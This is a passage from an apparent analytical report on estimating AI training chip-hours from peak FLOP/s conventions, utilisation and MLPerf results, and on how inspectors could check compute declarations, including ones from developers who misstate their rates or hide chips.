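The predictions based on 40% utilisation are all too low, so 40% is too optimistic for these runs. At 20% of the 16-bit peak, the predictions range from 0.50 to 1.73 times the actual hours, so all six are within a factor of two. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training with synthetic text, also assumes 20% for H100s, because its developers did not track utilisation for every job. Most of their chip-hours went to generating text, though, so the figure is weak evidence about utilisation in training.

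*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pretraining an Italian language model took about 235,000 A100-hours at an average MFU of 21%, with a peak of 31%. That average is also near 20%, but the run can't serve as a separate test, because its developers calculated the training compute from the chip-hours and utilisation.

Lowering the percentage doesn't help when a convention's errors vary a lot between runs. The headline prediction errors differ by a factor of 24 between PaLM and Trinity, the TPP errors by a factor of five, and the 16-bit and format errors by a factor of about 3.4. So six runs are too few to show which of the last two conventions is better if the inspector can choose the percentage, even though the 16-bit peak does much better than the format peak for DeepSeek-V3.

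### Architecture, cluster size and skill

The two runs with the lowest utilisation both trained mixture-of-experts models on new Blackwell chips, while Llama is a dense model trained on older chips. The table alone doesn't show how much of the difference in utilisation comes from the chip.

Atkins told VentureBeat that training Trinity on Hopper chips would probably have taken two to three months. That makes a B300 worth 1.8 to 2.8 Hopper chips for this model. The ratio of 16-bit peaks, 2.3, is in the middle of that range, while the TPP ratio of 3.4 is above it and would have meant 113 days on Hopper. If Atkins is right, the training run would have achieved only 80 to 125 TFLOP/s per chip on H100s, so most of its low utilisation comes from the model and software rather than the B300. This is one executive's estimate, and Arcee never ran the comparison.

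The 16-bit convention's good estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is also partly luck, because the speedup from FP8 happened to offset the efficiency lost to the mixture-of-experts design.

Upstage's account gives the clearest measure of the effect of engineering skill, because the chip and model stayed the same while Upstage improved throughput on the B200. Solar Open ran at 3,200 tokens per second on each H200 and at first only 4,000 on each B200, a gain of 25%, although the B200's 16-bit peak is 2.3 times as high. Several months of fixes raised the B200 figure to 7,200. If Upstage had stopped at 4,000, the 16-bit convention would have predicted 0.32 of the actual hours, the same as for Beam.

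One of those fixes concerned the number format. A step in the router converted values to FP32 for stability and didn't convert them back, so later matrix operations also ran in FP32. Correcting this made training 13.7% faster. Before the fix, the developers would have unknowingly declared the wrong format for part of the run.

Cluster size also affected speed. When Upstage went from 16 servers to 60, the speed per chip fell 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second. Reorganising how the chips exchanged gradients brought it back to 5,400. Trinity had problems with new hardware, as one of the first large runs on B300s. Sirovatka and colleagues report intermittent GPU faults, which new firmware gradually reduced, and a software upgrade late in the run that made training about 5% faster.

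### The case for each convention

Using the headline peak requires no cooperation from the developer and rarely flags an honest one. For the H100, 40% of the headline is 1,583 TFLOP/s, twice what NVIDIA's tuned FP8 benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B reaches. A declaration that fails this test is almost certainly missing chips. But DeepSeek could have declared about 440 of its 2,048 chips and passed. The convention is also unfair between vendors. Google advertised no sparse or low-precision floating-point peak for the TPU v4, so a developer with PaLM's efficiency on that chip could hide 24% of its chips, while one with Trinity's efficiency on B300s could hide 97%.

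The 16-bit peak varies less between vendors, and every chip in the test has one. Pilz and colleagues similarly measure AI supercomputers by advertised non-sparse peak and report their main trends at 16 bits. They also warn that theoretical performance does not necessarily correspond to usefulness for large-scale training. The 16-bit convention is weakest for dense models trained in FP4. In NVIDIA's June 2026 benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B ran in NVFP4 at about 3,430 TFLOP/s per GB300. For a run at that speed, the chip-hours predicted using the convention would be 3.4 times the actual figure, and an honest developer would appear to be hiding most of its chips.

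Using the format peak works better for that FP4 benchmark, giving 0.57 of the actual hours. The convention also makes sense, since the chip can multiply faster in a smaller format. It failed for DeepSeek-V3 because faster multiplication speeds up only part of each training step. An inspector could correct for this by assuming lower utilisation for smaller formats. But setting those percentages would require measured runs in each format, and an inspector who had those runs could do without the peak. The convention also requires knowing the format, which many developers don't disclose.

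TPP has an official definition, exporters already have to calculate it, and an inspector can use it without knowing the numeric format. But it counts the B300's extra FP4 speed, which did not speed up Beam, and counting it lowered the prediction from 0.32 to 0.21.

The measured rate gave the most accurate predictions in the table, with errors of at most 26%, partly because the runs were chosen to be comparable. If the inspector had predicted DeepSeek-V3 from Llama 4 Scout's 227 TFLOP/s, the result would have been 1.5 times the actual chip-hours, and Meta may not have trained Scout in FP8 at all. Predicting Llama 3.1 405B from the 4-billion-parameter Turkish legal model, which ran at 185 TFLOP/s on H100s, gives 1.85 times the actual chip-hours. The method therefore needs a run with a similar architecture and size, and for many combinations of chip and format no such run is public.

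### Exchange rates from MLPerf

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* could fill some of those gaps, because many companies run the same tests on different chips. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. Multiplying that time by the number of chips gives chip-hours, and dividing one chip's chip-hours by another's on the same test gives an exchange rate between them. This use of the results is unofficial, as NVIDIA notes when it calculates performance per GPU.

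In November 2025, 2,560 Blackwell GPUs finished the Llama 3.1 405B test in 18.79 minutes, three times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs. That speedup is somewhat larger than the GB200's 2.5-fold advantage over Hopper in TPP. The Blackwells trained in NVFP4 except for the last few steps, which ran in FP8 to recover accuracy.

A few months earlier, each Blackwell had been equivalent to fewer Hoppers. According to NVIDIA, NVFP4 and better software improved performance per Blackwell by 42% over the previous round. Without that gain, a Blackwell would have been equivalent to about 2.1 Hoppers.

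MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), in which companies describe their own results, reports that AMD's performance in fine-tuning Llama 2 70B rose by a factor of 3.5 between the MI300X in an 8-bit format and the MI355X in MXFP4. The chips' dense peaks in those formats differ by a factor of 3.8 and their TPP by a factor of 1.9. AMD's software also improved between the two tests. The test trains only a small set of added weights, so the ratio may not hold for pretraining.

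In the same document, KRAI, a British benchmarking company, reports that this fine-tuning test took 30% to 35% longer on GH200s than on the same number of H200s. Peak figures would not predict this difference, because both products use Hopper GPUs with nearly the same arithmetic peaks. KRAI thinks the gap is largely due to power draw, which was about 510 watts for the GH200s during training and about 700 watts for the H200s.

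### Why a benchmark rate may not transfer

The number of chips in a test can matter more than the type. These results are from the June 2026 round:

| Test | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 GB300 | 5.54 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096 GB300 | 3.09 | 211 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | 276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 B200 | 96.46 | 12.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64 B200 | 26.98 | 28.8 |
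| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 B200 | 16.54 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 GB200 | 4.46 | 76.1 |

Quadrupling the number of GB300s raised the chip-hours in CoreWeave's DeepSeek-V3 results by 46%, although the cloud company describes the scaling as near-linear. The effect is much larger for small models. Comparing the two Llama 3.1 8B results without looking at cluster size would make a GB200 seem less than a quarter as fast as a B200, even though the GB200's rated peak is 11% higher. An inspector should compare only clusters of similar size.

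Time to a target quality also depends on how the model learns. The computer maker HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack in 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, a period of smaller updates at the start of training, cut the time to 158 minutes, and also using smaller batches cut it to 50. The model reached the target after far less training, so HPE's chips could have run at the same speed in all three runs. HPE submitted these results to MLPerf's Open division, which allows such changes. The Closed division's stricter rules make it the better source for exchange rates, although batch size can still vary with the size of the cluster.

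Benchmarks also go out of date quickly as software improves. NVIDIA raised the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 by 27% in three months without changing the hardware. The 2025 GB200 benchmark predicted Solar Open's chip-hours well, but the June 2026 benchmark on the same chip would have predicted only 40% of them.

These tests last minutes or hours, so they also leave out most of the failures and restarts of a run that lasts months. But others can easily reuse expert tuning once someone has published the recipe. Ten of AMD's partners submitted results on its chips, and their Llama results were within 6% of AMD's own.

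MLPerf times give ratios between chips, so an inspector needs a real run to turn them into a delivered rate. Multiplying Llama 3.1 405B's 342 TFLOP/s by an MLPerf ratio of three gives 1,026 TFLOP/s for a Blackwell. That might be a fair estimate for a large dense model in NVFP4. Using it for Trinity would give only 22% of the actual chip-hours, a worse estimate than the 16-bit convention gives.

### Developers who report a false rate

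A developer can also lie about its delivered rate, overstating or understating it depending on what the inspector checks. If the inspector checks whether the declared chips were enough to train a known model, a developer with hidden chips wants to overstate its rate. Dense peaks and MLPerf results limit how much it can overstate the rate.

A developer that wants to appear short of capacity has the opposite incentive, to understate the rate. Suppose it has 30,000 H100s for 90 days, or 64.8 million chip-hours, and says that it could not have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The claim would be true at 342 TFLOP/s per chip, which gives 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but false at 450 TFLOP/s, which gives 1.05 × 10^26. Understating the rate would also help the developer in the check that Baker and colleagues describe, because the declared work would seem to use more chip-hours and leave fewer to explain.

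This objection is strong because honest developers can also have very low rates. Trinity ran at 227 TFLOP/s on chips that reach well over 1,000 in tuned benchmarks. An inspector who treated every slow run as deception would wrongly accuse many developers whose software was just immature.

A developer that understates its delivered rate, which is C divided by chip-hours, must also understate C or overstate the chip-hours. If the inspector can estimate C from the model's parameters and tokens, the developer would need false records of how long the run took or how many chips it used. Erben and colleagues suggest checking such records against billing and performance data from cloud providers, though this works less well when the developer owns its data centre or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider. They also suggest estimating hardware hours from energy use, but an H100 can draw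 nearly full power at moderate utilisation, so energy records are better evidence of how long chips ran than of how fast they ran.

An inspector could also ask the developer to restart the real training code from a saved checkpoint and measure its speed for an hour. The developer might slow the chips down during the test, perhaps by limiting their power, which made chips take longer to do the same work in KRAI's results. The inspector should therefore record power and clock speed during the test and compare them with logs from the original run. Vendors' benchmarks are a further check, because vendors compete on speed and have no reason to make their chips look slow.

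For capacity claims, the highest rate anyone has reached with a similar model on that chip is safer to use than the developer's own average. A developer that was slow last year may be much faster now, as Upstage was after a few months of work.

### What a declaration should contain

Existing disclosure standards include some of what an inspector needs. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pretraining, uses definitions that cover training compute, hardware hours, and the type and amount of hardware. But hours need only one significant figure, so a developer that used 1.4 million chip-hours could report 1 million. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the number format and utilisation in each phase of training, and how the developer estimated compute. They recommend cluster-wide averages instead of logs for every GPU, because in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs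 some hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

Eight fields would be enough to repeat the calculations in the tables above. Reflection has published nearly all of them for Beam:

| Field | Beam's pretraining |
|---|---|
| Exact chip variant | NVIDIA B300 Max-Q, in GB300 racks |
| Number of packages | 6,144 in use and 768 spares |
| Format in each training phase | BF16 in pretraining |
| Dense peak used | 2,250 TFLOP/s |
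| Model FLOP formula | 6 × active parameters per token, with the output layer but without the input embedding or attention |
| Delivered rate | 473 TFLOP/s at full speed, 287 over all chip-hours |
| Recomputation | Excluded from the FLOP count |
| Idle time | Excluded from the 473, included in the 287 |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows why the exact chip variant matters. It gives the peak of a "B300 Max-Q", and NVIDIA has long used the name Max-Q for power-saving versions of its chips. An inspector who saw only "GB300" would look up a higher peak.

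The choice of FLOP formula affects the chip-hour estimate even when a developer reports training speed in both FLOP/s and tokens per second. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 trains DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 TFLOP/s and 6,338 tokens per second. Under the simple rule, that token rate corresponds to only 1,407 TFLOP/s. An inspector who calculated C with the simple rule and divided by 1,648 TFLOP/s would therefore underestimate the chip-hours by 15%.

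Recomputation needs its own field because it's still common. Upstage found that recomputing all activations was worthwhile for Solar Open because it freed enough memory for larger batches. A rate that included the repeated work would be about a third too high.

Developers can mix different definitions of time even within one table. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, lists about 53,000 H200-hours across seven stages. The list leaves out retries and discarded runs, but the 4,977 hours for one stage include all the time the cluster was allocated, including start-up and recovery. Readers can allow for this difference because the report discloses it, but they couldn't if a developer declared only the total.

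With these fields, an inspector can check whether a declaration is internally consistent. Dividing Beam's training compute by its chip-hours gives the 287 TFLOP/s in the table. If Reflection had left 2,000 of its chips out of the declaration, the same division would have given 426 TFLOP/s. The inspector could then have asked how the run averaged 426 TFLOP/s despite 103 interruptions when it never exceeded 473 TFLOP/s at full speed.
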